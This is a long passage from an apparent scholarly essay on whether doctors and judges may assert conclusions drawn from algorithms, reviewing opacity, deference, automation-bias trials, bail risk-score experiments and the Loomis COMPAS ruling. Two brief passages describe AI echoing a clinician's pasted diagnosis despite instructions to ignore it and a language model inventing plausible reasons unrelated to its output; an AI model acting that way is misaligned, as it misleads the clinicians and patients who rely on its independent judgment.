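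The point about credentials also applies more strongly to software, because Matilda's training has given her practice in judging colleagues but perhaps very little in judging software. A patient who believes the classifier because Matilda does is relying on her ability to judge software, which perhaps nobody has tested.

These replies to Lackey give judges less support. Bird and Hills defend second-hand assertions only in science and medicine, and they leave open whether someone who makes a moral claim must reach it through his own understanding of what matters. A judge might properly take the likelihood of reoffending from someone else, as the family doctor takes a blood count. But whether a man deserves prison is partly a moral question, and even a perfectly accurate risk score wouldn't entitle the judge to answer it second-hand.

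### Whether an opaque output gives knowledge

Bird and Hills's defence of Matilda depends on her knowing the diagnosis. Some philosophers doubt that a doctor can get knowledge from an *opaque* program, one whose route from input to output nobody can explain. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe how a deep neural network can be opaque. The program passes a scan through layers of calculations, each simple enough for anyone to follow. But training may set millions of weights, and even the developers may be unable to say why those weights lead from this scan to this result. COMPAS isn't opaque in this way because it uses a simple weighted sum.

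*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opacity can deprive a doctor of knowledge. In its example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system might be malfunctioning, the doctor has no way to check its output, and a mistake could be very serious. The paper concludes that if the doctor's belief is true, it is true by luck and so isn't knowledge. Similarly, someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it.

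Many philosophers express this idea as a *safety* condition, which says that a person knows something only if their belief couldn't easily have been false. The paper defends its own version, Safety\*, and argues that the doctor's belief could easily be false relative to his perspective, even though he has evidence that the system is reliable.

A lot depends on judging the matter from the doctor's perspective. If the system is working and rarely breaks down, then in an ordinary sense his belief couldn't easily have been false. The belief of the person looking at the stopped clock could easily have been false. A family doctor also can't tell from a printed blood count whether the laboratory's equipment was faulty that morning. If being unable to check were enough to rule out knowledge, she wouldn't know that her patient was anaemic.

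Opacity might still matter if it makes faults harder to notice. A technician can inspect a blood analyser, but nobody can see from a network's weights that it will misread one kind of scan. A hospital could run scans with known diagnoses through the program every morning, which would make an unnoticed breakdown less likely. This test would not reveal errors on kinds of scan it left out.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma took a different approach in 2021, according to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). They proposed that users could judge whether they were justified in believing a program's output using *reliability indicators*. These indicators are external to the algorithm, so users can check them even if it stays opaque. Matilda might, for example, ask how the classifier had performed on earlier scans and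 whether it had worked well in similar hospitals. Their proposal resembles the instrument view described earlier.

Both sides may be right, because someone can be justified in believing something without knowing it. A person who reads a stopped clock, for example, has good reason to believe the time it shows. Matilda's choice of words then depends on which norm governs assertion. The reliability indicators may be enough for her to say "the lesion is malignant" if she needs only a justified belief, but they may not be enough if she must know what she asserts.

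Another doubt concerns the software's error rate rather than its opacity. Many philosophers think that a person who holds one lottery ticket in a million doesn't know that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. If 99 in 100 flags are correct, Matilda can be sure that she will eventually tell a healthy patient he has cancer, and she can't identify him in advance. But unlike the lottery odds, the flag depends on this patient's scan. Pathologists also make occasional mistakes, and we don't conclude that they never know a diagnosis. So a small error rate alone doesn't seem to settle whether Matilda knows that a patient has cancer.

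### An obligation to follow the better judge

Bjerring and Busch think a doctor could be obliged to accept an opaque output. They argue that a family doctor who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the view of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If a program outperformed the specialist in both respects, the specialist should likewise adopt the program's view.

Their argument is about future systems that they assume will be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any doctor. They acknowledge that existing comparisons of programs and doctors need careful interpretation. In one study of retinal disease, a program made errors in 5.5% of cases and the two best specialists in 6.7% and 6.8%, but the gap between the program and the clinicians narrowed considerably once the clinicians could also see patients' histories and notes. They also allow exceptions to the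 obligation. A doctor might have practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or a patient might have a right to refuse diagnosis by AI.

They then argue that meeting this obligation can prevent a doctor from treating a patient as a partner in the decision. They imagine a network that has found surprising links between hundreds of patient characteristics and an aggressive breast cancer. It estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of developing the disease. Her doctor accepts this and tells her. When she asks why *her* risk is so high, he can say only that the program is very accurate and has analysed a great deal of data about people like her. Bjerring and Busch doubt that most patients would find this even minimally informative.

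The problem becomes more serious when Mary has to choose a treatment. The network ranks surgical removal of both breasts far above the hormonal treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can discuss the side effects of each, but he can't explain why the network predicts that the hormonal treatment will fail. The paper concludes that she can't make a properly informed decision.

The philosopher Alex John London points out that ordinary medicine is often opaque too. Doctors may prescribe a drug that works even though nobody understands how. Bjerring and Busch reply that the doctor can at least describe the patients in the drug's trials and how researchers measured its effect. A network might instead rely on a mixture of hair colour, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy that nobody can make sense of.

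This reply seems to exaggerate the difference. A hospital that tested the network properly could also tell Mary how many women it had tested it on, how old they were and how often its predictions came true. It couldn't tell her which of her characteristics produced the 92%, but a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug often can't say why it should work for her in particular either. Mary mainly lacks something to act on, such as a cause of her risk that she could change.

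Even if Bjerring and Busch are right about the obligation, it concerns what a doctor should believe and doesn't settle what she may say. Matilda could be obliged to believe that a lesion is malignant because the program is a better judge than she is. But if she told Derek that it was malignant, she would still have to answer for the claim, and the only reason she could give him would be that the program is a better judge.

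### When the doctor and the software disagree

So far the doctor has had no view of her own. Pozzi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an experienced clinician, Dr Parker, disagrees with the software's recommendation. Her patient is 75 and has a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary program that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely without giving blood thinners.

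She could defer to the program, overrule it or ask another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues think each may sometimes be right, but object to each as a general policy.

The program has compared this patient's data with those of similar patients, but she has also seen that the patient is stable and heard about bad experiences with blood thinners. Deferring would make sense if the program had all her information and used it better. Pozzi and colleagues add that published claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that a policy of deferring could encourage doctors to rely too much on software.

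Many guidelines require that a clinician be able to overrule an algorithm, which keeps a person in charge. Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't specify when she should do so. A doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could discard good advice. As an example of the danger, they cite a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured on a roller coaster after someone overruled its computerised safety system. They admit that there is little documentation of similar cases in hospitals.

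In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) defend asking another doctor for a second opinion. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons, and one may persuade the other or they may agree to run another test. Kempt and Nagel think software can't take part in such an exchange. A doctor can't persuade it with arguments, because it responds only to data. If she could adjust its settings until the result looked sensible, it would no longer be a check on her judgment. Some methods show which features of a scan influenced the result, but she has to interpret those features herself, so the reasons are hers and not the program's.

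This leaves her with the burden of proof. She is responsible for the final diagnosis but can neither confirm the program's result nor explain what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a *rule of disagreement*. The doctor first makes her own diagnosis. If the program agrees, she can treat this as confirmation and needs to do nothing more. If it contradicts her, she must get a second opinion from another physician. They make an exception for places without doctors, where a diagnosis from software may be better than none.

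A hospital could now attach a language model to the classifier to respond to the doctor's arguments, but that wouldn't necessarily meet Kempt and Nagel's objection. The model could generate plausible reasons for the flag that had played no part in producing it.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and he disagrees with her diagnosis but dies before he can explain why. Kempt and Nagel say that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer be responsible for it. But if Nancy had died just after speaking to Matilda, Bird and Hills could still say that Matilda knew the diagnosis and could tell Derek. Unlike Matilda, the doctor has her own evidence against what her colleague said, and that may be why she can't simply adopt his diagnosis, whether or not he is alive to answer for it.

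To see how much the rule could achieve, suppose that doctors at the hospital described earlier are as accurate as its classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that their errors are independent of the program's and of one another's. Out of 1,000 patients, the first doctor and the classifier both flag 50, of whom about 40 have cancer. Their agreement raises the chance of cancer to 81%, from 32% after a single flag. They disagree about 180 patients, of whom 9 have cancer. If a second doctor reads those 180 scans and flags one, the chance that the patient has cancer is again 32%, so the patient still needs a biopsy even though the second doctor has broken the tie.

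The benefit of agreement depends heavily on the doctors and the classifier making their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, agreement would leave the chance of cancer at 32%. Some overlap is likely if developers trained the classifier on doctors' opinions of scans. Pozzi and colleagues similarly object that the rule demands an explanation only when the doctor and the program disagree, although both may be wrong when they agree. Another group of researchers calls agreement on a wrong answer "false confirmation" and warns that it can make a doctor more confident in the mistake.

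Pozzi and colleagues also point out that Dr Parker may not have time to find a colleague, because a clot in the lung needs prompt treatment. The colleague might recommend a third treatment, which would leave three opinions to reconcile.

They would have Dr Parker ask what she and the program disagree about. The two may have different evidence, or may weigh the same evidence differently. The program's recommendation may also guard against the clot, while she is more cautious about bleeding. Depending on the answer, she could repeat a test, look for more evidence or change the dose. In their example, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the program had first proposed.

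This is sensible advice for choosing a treatment, though a compromise isn't always better than the options it falls between. It helps less with a diagnosis, because a compromise can't settle whether a lesion is malignant. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for all disagreements. A large hospital may still want one for routine scans, where it can't expect a doctor to investigate the source of every disagreement. Kempt and Nagel's rule has the advantage that people can follow it.

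### What the oncologist can say

Suppose again that biopsies confirm 99 in 100 of the classifier's flags, and that the oncologist has only the flag to go on. Lackey wrote about colleagues, but if her view extends to software, the oncologist shouldn't give the diagnosis yet, even if she admits she can't defend it. She could say, "The program flagged your scan. I haven't examined it myself, so I can't give you a diagnosis today."

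Bird and Hills would let a clinician say "The lesion is malignant", provided she knows it is. Benton would too, but he thinks she should correct the impression that she can explain the diagnosis. She might add, "I haven't been through the scan myself yet, so I can't tell you much more. Let's meet on Thursday and go over it properly." He also mentions wordings that claim less, such as "The test results indicate that you have cancer".

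If *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* is right, the clinician doesn't know that the lesion is malignant. She could say, "The program's result points to cancer. The program is usually right, but I can't check this result, so I don't know yet." Durán and Jongsma's approach supports a more confident statement: "I believe the lesion is malignant, because 99 in 100 of the lesions this program flagged have turned out to be malignant." The patient could then ask who compiled that figure.

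On Bjerring and Busch's account, Mary's doctor would say, "Your risk of developing this cancer is 92%. The program that estimated it is more accurate than I am, but I can't tell you why your risk is so high." He would be honest and would have met his obligation to believe the more accurate source, but in their view he would have left Mary unable to make an informed decision.

Kempt and Nagel require the oncologist to read the scan before she looks at the software's result. If the result matches her reading, she can say, "I think the lesion is malignant, and the software supports that." If it doesn't, she can say, "Your scan looks clear to me, but the software flagged it, so I've asked a colleague to look."

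Dr Parker could explain her disagreement in more detail: "You have a small clot in your lung. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. I'm worried about bleeding, and I know you are too, so I suggest a short course."

The oncologist doesn't need to settle this dispute before she tells a patient about a result from the classifier the hospital actually has. Nobody in the dispute has given a reason to object if she says, "The program flagged your scan. About a third of the patients it flags here have cancer, so I'd like to do a biopsy."

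## How far algorithmic advice changes what clinicians and judges conclude

An oncologist who says "I think the lesion is malignant, and the software supports that" implies that she reached the diagnosis herself, but she may be wrong about that. If the software hadn't flagged the scan, she might have thought the same lesion harmless. A clinician or judge with *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, can sincerely present the software's conclusion as their own.

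Researchers can estimate the effect of algorithmic advice by comparing many professionals, or many cases, with and without it. They can't observe what a particular clinician would have said without the software, because nobody can rerun the consultation.

### Agreement and influence

How often a professional agrees with the software is the easiest thing to count, but agreement is weak evidence that the software changed the professional's conclusion. Suppose again that a doctor and a classifier each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and make their errors independently. They would agree on 820 of 1,000 patients even if the doctor never looked at the classifier's output.

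Override rates have the same weakness. Lansing found that probation staff in New York overrode 1% of recommendations. This may reflect deference, but without a record of what the staff would have chosen on their own, one can't tell whether they agreed with the recommendations or disagreed and thought an override wasn't worth the trouble.

Asking professionals for a judgment both before and after they see the advice is more informative. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, the physician saw a response from CORA and could revise. CORA uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites passages from them. Accuracy rose from 70.8%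 to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. About 18% of the correct final answers therefore differed from the physician's first answer.

Chanda and colleagues also measured whether the physicians changed their minds at the right times, using two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and the program was right. It is the share of these in which the physician switched to the program's answer.
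- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the physician was right at first and the program was wrong. It is the share of these in which the physician kept the original answer.

The physicians in the study gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the program contradicted it. They scored 64.3% on AI reliance and 64.6% on self-reliance, so they weren't simply copying the program. A physician who always copied it would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

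A clinician who changes her mind after seeing an algorithm's output isn't always deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the grade, some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The data would show a switch whether a resident merely trusted the AI or looked again and saw the finding herself, but only in the second case would she have her own grounds for the diagnosis.

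### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Good programs make few mistakes, so some researchers add mistakes on purpose to study how physicians respond to them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

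Assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who had the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and the others averaged 73.3%; after adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants used it.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was around 28 points. The result shows that many conclusions depended on what the software displayed. However, every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show how many would have been right without it. Some who received a false lead would have missed the diagnosis anyway, and lost only the help that the other group got.

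The best-known earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

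The lack of a correct suggestion could hardly explain a drop in accuracy to 19.8%, unless inexperienced radiologists misread four in five mammograms on their own or the mammograms with wrong suggestions were exceptionally hard. But the experiment was artificial, because no AI produced the suggestions and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

Experience seems to offer some protection in other fields too. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary-care physicians on middle-ear infections. On its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis, students scored 1.4 and physicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the experienced physicians also scored lower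 than students (0.68 against 1.1) on a second index, which rises when people stick to their own mistakes although the AI is right.

Harmful deference can be rare when a program is accurate, even if physicians remain susceptible to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI's predictions. The displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The second figure might matter more to a patient for whom the AI was wrong than to a hospital manager.

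### Physicians who ignore good advice

Clinicians can also make too little use of algorithmic advice. Pranav Rajpurkar's team had 227 radiologists interpret chest X-rays with and without an AI that outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which reports a talk by Rajpurkar, access to the AI didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average because they gave its output too little weight, which he calls "automation neglect". *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians who could use GPT-4 showed no statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning over those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone.

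Neglect and automation bias can occur in the same group of physicians. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians failed to take correct advice in about a third of the cases where they needed it, and gave up correct answers in about a third of the cases where the program was wrong. Telling them to trust the program more would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second, because they lacked a way to tell which advice to trust.

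Neglect of algorithmic advice also complicates the idea that a conclusion is better when it is the professional's own. The radiologists who discounted the AI could truthfully say they had read the X-rays themselves, but many of their patients would have been better off if the radiologists had given its output more weight.

### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

It would be unethical to plant false risk scores in real bail hearings, so much of the research on judges, including Albright (2019) and Stevenson and Doleac (2022), relies on cut-off scores or the gradual introduction of a tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a genuine score.

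The tool in both places was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A locally adapted formula turns the scores into a recommendation about release, which the judge may ignore. In Dane County, the main choice was between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the person go without depositing money. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court employees numbered the cases in order of arrival and supplied the PSA only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

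Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 69.9% of the time when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% of the time when they had. The second figure alone would overstate the PSA's influence, since showing judges the recommendation increased agreement by less than six percentage points. The effect was largest where the PSA recommended cash bail. Judges imposed it in 43% of those cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it.

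The experiment's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), describes the same pattern. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% received signature bonds when the PSA was unavailable and 45% when it was available. Most of that difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% of cases to 30%. When the PSA was available, the lawyers on both sides had it too, so part of its effect may have come through their arguments and not from the judge's own reading of the score.

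Researchers can't directly measure whether the PSA made decisions more accurate, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after release on a signature bond. Let *R* be the unknown share of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, *C* the share who get cash bail, and *M* the share who get a signature bond and then commit a crime. The share who rightly got cash bail is *R* − *M*, so the share who got it needlessly is *C* − (*R* − *M*). Adding this to *M*, the judge's visible mistakes, gives an error rate of 2*M* + *C* − *R*. Because chance decided which cases came with a PSA, *R* should be the same in both groups, and it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

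This comparison showed no significant improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the result in September 2025. They also found that judges did better than the PSA's recommendations alone, which would have imposed needless cash bail more often. Griffin and colleagues likewise found that 28% of cases with a PSA and 27% of those without one led to new criminal activity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

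Showing judges the PSA had almost the same effect on agreement in Utah as in Dane County, although Utah's judges disagreed with it much more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 Utah cases in which judges decided from a file, without a hearing, so no lawyer could argue from the score. The judges were far harsher than the PSA. The published percentages imply that their decisions matched its recommendation in about 42% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 48% when they had. Both rates are more than 25 points below Dane County's.

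The PSA led to more cash bail for some people in Wisconsin but to more releases in Utah. When it recommended release without bail, Utah judges granted it in about 20% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. When it recommended something stricter, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference. In both places, the PSA had the most effect in cases where judges would otherwise have disagreed with it most.

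The Utah figures also show that a raw override rate would be misleading, because judges often decide against the PSA's recommendation even when they haven't seen it. Judges who had the PSA imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 46.1% of all their cases, while judges who didn't have it made the same kind of decision in 52.7% of theirs.

### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

In the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of general training still followed errors planted in the advice, which suggests that such training isn't enough. It may have helped, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

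The evidence so far suggests that physicians who can read a program's reasons may not notice when those reasons are bad. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that used written cases. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

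Chanda and colleagues' results may show why. They asked the physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer correct. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. Citations seem to work as reasons should, but physicians can also find apparent support for a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

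A warning about the particular case might work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

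This is the clearest success among the remedies, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The traffic-light ratings came from three other language models. If a red light led physicians to examine the case more closely, their conclusions rested more on their own judgment, but if they simply dropped the advice, they were deferring to those three models instead of the first.

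Kempt and Nagel's rule uses a different remedy, which is to have the doctor make a diagnosis before looking at the program's. The most direct test of this remedy involved trainee teachers rather than doctors. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainees planned lessons with AI recommendations, some of them misleading. Those who first made their own plan were less likely to reproduce a misleading recommendation. Most of the benefit came in the trials where the AI was wrong.

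In medicine, seeing the advice first has made less difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 American clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The gap between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of that size. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did score significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points.

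The results of the two experiments may be consistent. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 87% by itself, so its influence usually helped. The teachers benefited from judging first when the advice was bad. If so, a hospital would gain most from requiring clinicians to judge first where its software makes many errors or where an error would be especially harmful. If the software is better than the clinicians, the requirement could reduce accuracy somewhat, although the hospital might still want it because it leaves a record of what the clinician thought.

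Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians can influence the AI's answers. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the program along with the case, which the program was supposed to analyse independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The clinician's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it was instructed to disregard them. If an oncologist types "I think this is malignant" and the program agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. Kempt and Nagel's rule would count that agreement as confirmation, so the rule also needs to require that the software give its answer before it sees her diagnosis.

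Rajpurkar proposes a more radical approach in which the AI would read the cases it was confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. This might prevent both bias and neglect. But in the cases the AI read alone, no clinician would form a conclusion for it to influence, and the patient could not ask anyone who had examined the scan.

### Whose conclusion it was

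All these experiments measure influence across many cases. For Dane County defendants with a score of 5, making the PSA available reduced signature bonds by 13 in every 100. A defendant whose judge saw the score can't tell from this whether he would otherwise have gone home without paying, because researchers know what happened to similar people without the score but not what his judge would have done without it.

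Recording clinicians' first judgments would help show how far an algorithm changed their conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends that hospitals record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examine changes from correct to incorrect as well as the reverse. From this record, a patient could learn that his oncologist had read the scan as clear until she saw the software's flag. The diagnosis would then have originated with the software, in the sense that she wouldn't have made it otherwise.

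Sometimes the origin would still be unclear, because clinicians help to produce what the software displays. The same review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, using a program that assessed thyroid lumps. The program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. When an operator defers to a wrong result, her own poor scan may have contributed to the error.

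None of this determines who is answerable. Suppose the oncologist changed her mind only because of the flag, then told the patient "the lesion is malignant". On Marsili's account, she owes him a response because of what she asserted, however she came to believe it. But the origin of her belief affects how good a response she can give. If the flag led her to notice an irregular border, she can show it to him, but if she merely trusted the flag, she can offer only the program's track record.

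The experiments bear on how much to blame the oncologist for a mistake. If trained physicians regularly follow planted errors, a hospital that gives its oncologists a fallible program and two minutes per scan can predict that some of them will follow the program's errors too. It would be unfair to blame each such mistake on the oncologist alone. The patient therefore has a complaint against the hospital as well as the oncologist, but that doesn't show that the hospital told him he had cancer.

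The judge in the Loomis case may have been right that he would have passed the same sentence without the COMPAS scores. The judges in Dane County would probably have made most of the same decisions without the PSA too. But unless the Loomis judge had settled on a sentence before he read the scores, he was estimating what he would have done, and the physicians who followed planted errors might have given equally sincere estimates. Even if he was correct, that would show only that the scores hadn't changed the sentence. He had still told Loomis that the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk", and Loomis could ask him which tool had suggested that.

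## How courts treat machine outputs and judges who rely on them

Loomis objected to what the judge had told him, but he had to put his objection in terms that an appeal court could act on. Courts ask whether a judge or jury may consider a piece of information and whom the other side may question about it, but they seldom ask who made a claim.

### What Loomis objected to

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the Department of Corrections gave the judge a background report on him. The attached COMPAS assessment rated him a high risk on all three scales, which cover the period before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report said that the scores weren't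 meant for deciding whether to imprison someone, or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge also cited them in ruling out probation, and gave Loomis six years in prison and five of supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that the use of the score had violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't verify that the judge had accurate information, because Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, while the score described a group, and he objected that the software took his sex into account.

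The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all of these arguments. On secrecy, it pointed out that the assessment listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 previous arrests, and that Loomis could have corrected any mistakes. A defendant can therefore dispute whether police arrested him 12 times, but he can't find out how much the arrests added to his score or argue that they added too much. On sex, the two sides disagreed about what COMPAS did. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared him with other men. The court held that using sex made the predictions more accurate. On individual sentencing, it thought that a score gave the judge fuller information about the defendant, provided that other factors also supported the sentence.

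At the hearing, Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. So Loomis was objecting to one of the reasons the judge gave for the six-year sentence, not to its length.

### Considering a score and relying on it

The court did bar judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may consider the score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for that supervision. The score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

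These rules are hard to follow together. A judge who decides that a man can't live safely in the community has more or less decided to imprison him. If judges can use a low score to keep an offender out of prison, offenders with high scores will tend to go there. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes someone who also says that a high score will make prison more likely, other things being equal, whatever the court instructs.

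Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. She said that relying on something means depending on it, while considering it means observing it and weighing it with other things. The trial judge had described his use of the score similarly, as "an observation" that reinforced what he already thought about Loomis's history and crimes. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight.

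Whether a judge can use a score in this way without endorsing it depends on what he uses it for. The trial judge said both that the score supported his findings and that it made no difference to the sentence. These statements are consistent, just as someone who is sure how to spell a word may become surer by checking a dictionary, though he would have spelled it the same way anyway. But a dictionary can confirm a spelling only if its entry is right, and a judge who becomes more confident in his findings because of a high score is likewise treating the score as correct, or at least as correct often enough to count.

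The judge could accept only part of what the label suggests. He could say, "People with your score commit new crimes more often than most offenders do, and I take that as some evidence about you, along with your record on supervision." He would then be vouching for a claim about a group and for its relevance to Loomis, without saying that Loomis will probably reoffend. He could also avoid vouching for anything by using a high score only as a prompt to reread the file. If he then based his decision entirely on what he found there, the score would have influenced him but wouldn't be among his reasons.

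The judge in Loomis's case did neither of these things. He listed "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" among his grounds for refusing probation. Roggensack's distinction is about how much weight a judge gives a score. It doesn't show that a judge can give a score some weight without accepting any of its content.

Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, would have gone further and required a judge who considers a risk tool to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That is close to what Sparrow and Flenady expect of anyone who vouches for a machine. But she also described how poorly prepared her own court was to do this. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked, and the lawyers could tell them very little. Northpointe was willing to answer for the tool and had offered to file a brief about its history and accuracy, but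 the court refused without giving a reason. The judge who had cited the tool to Loomis did not know how it weighed his answers.

### Five warnings

The court also ordered that any background report containing a COMPAS assessment carry a written notice for the judge. The notice says that:

- the maker keeps the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual;
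- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population;
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected the notice to change as research progressed.

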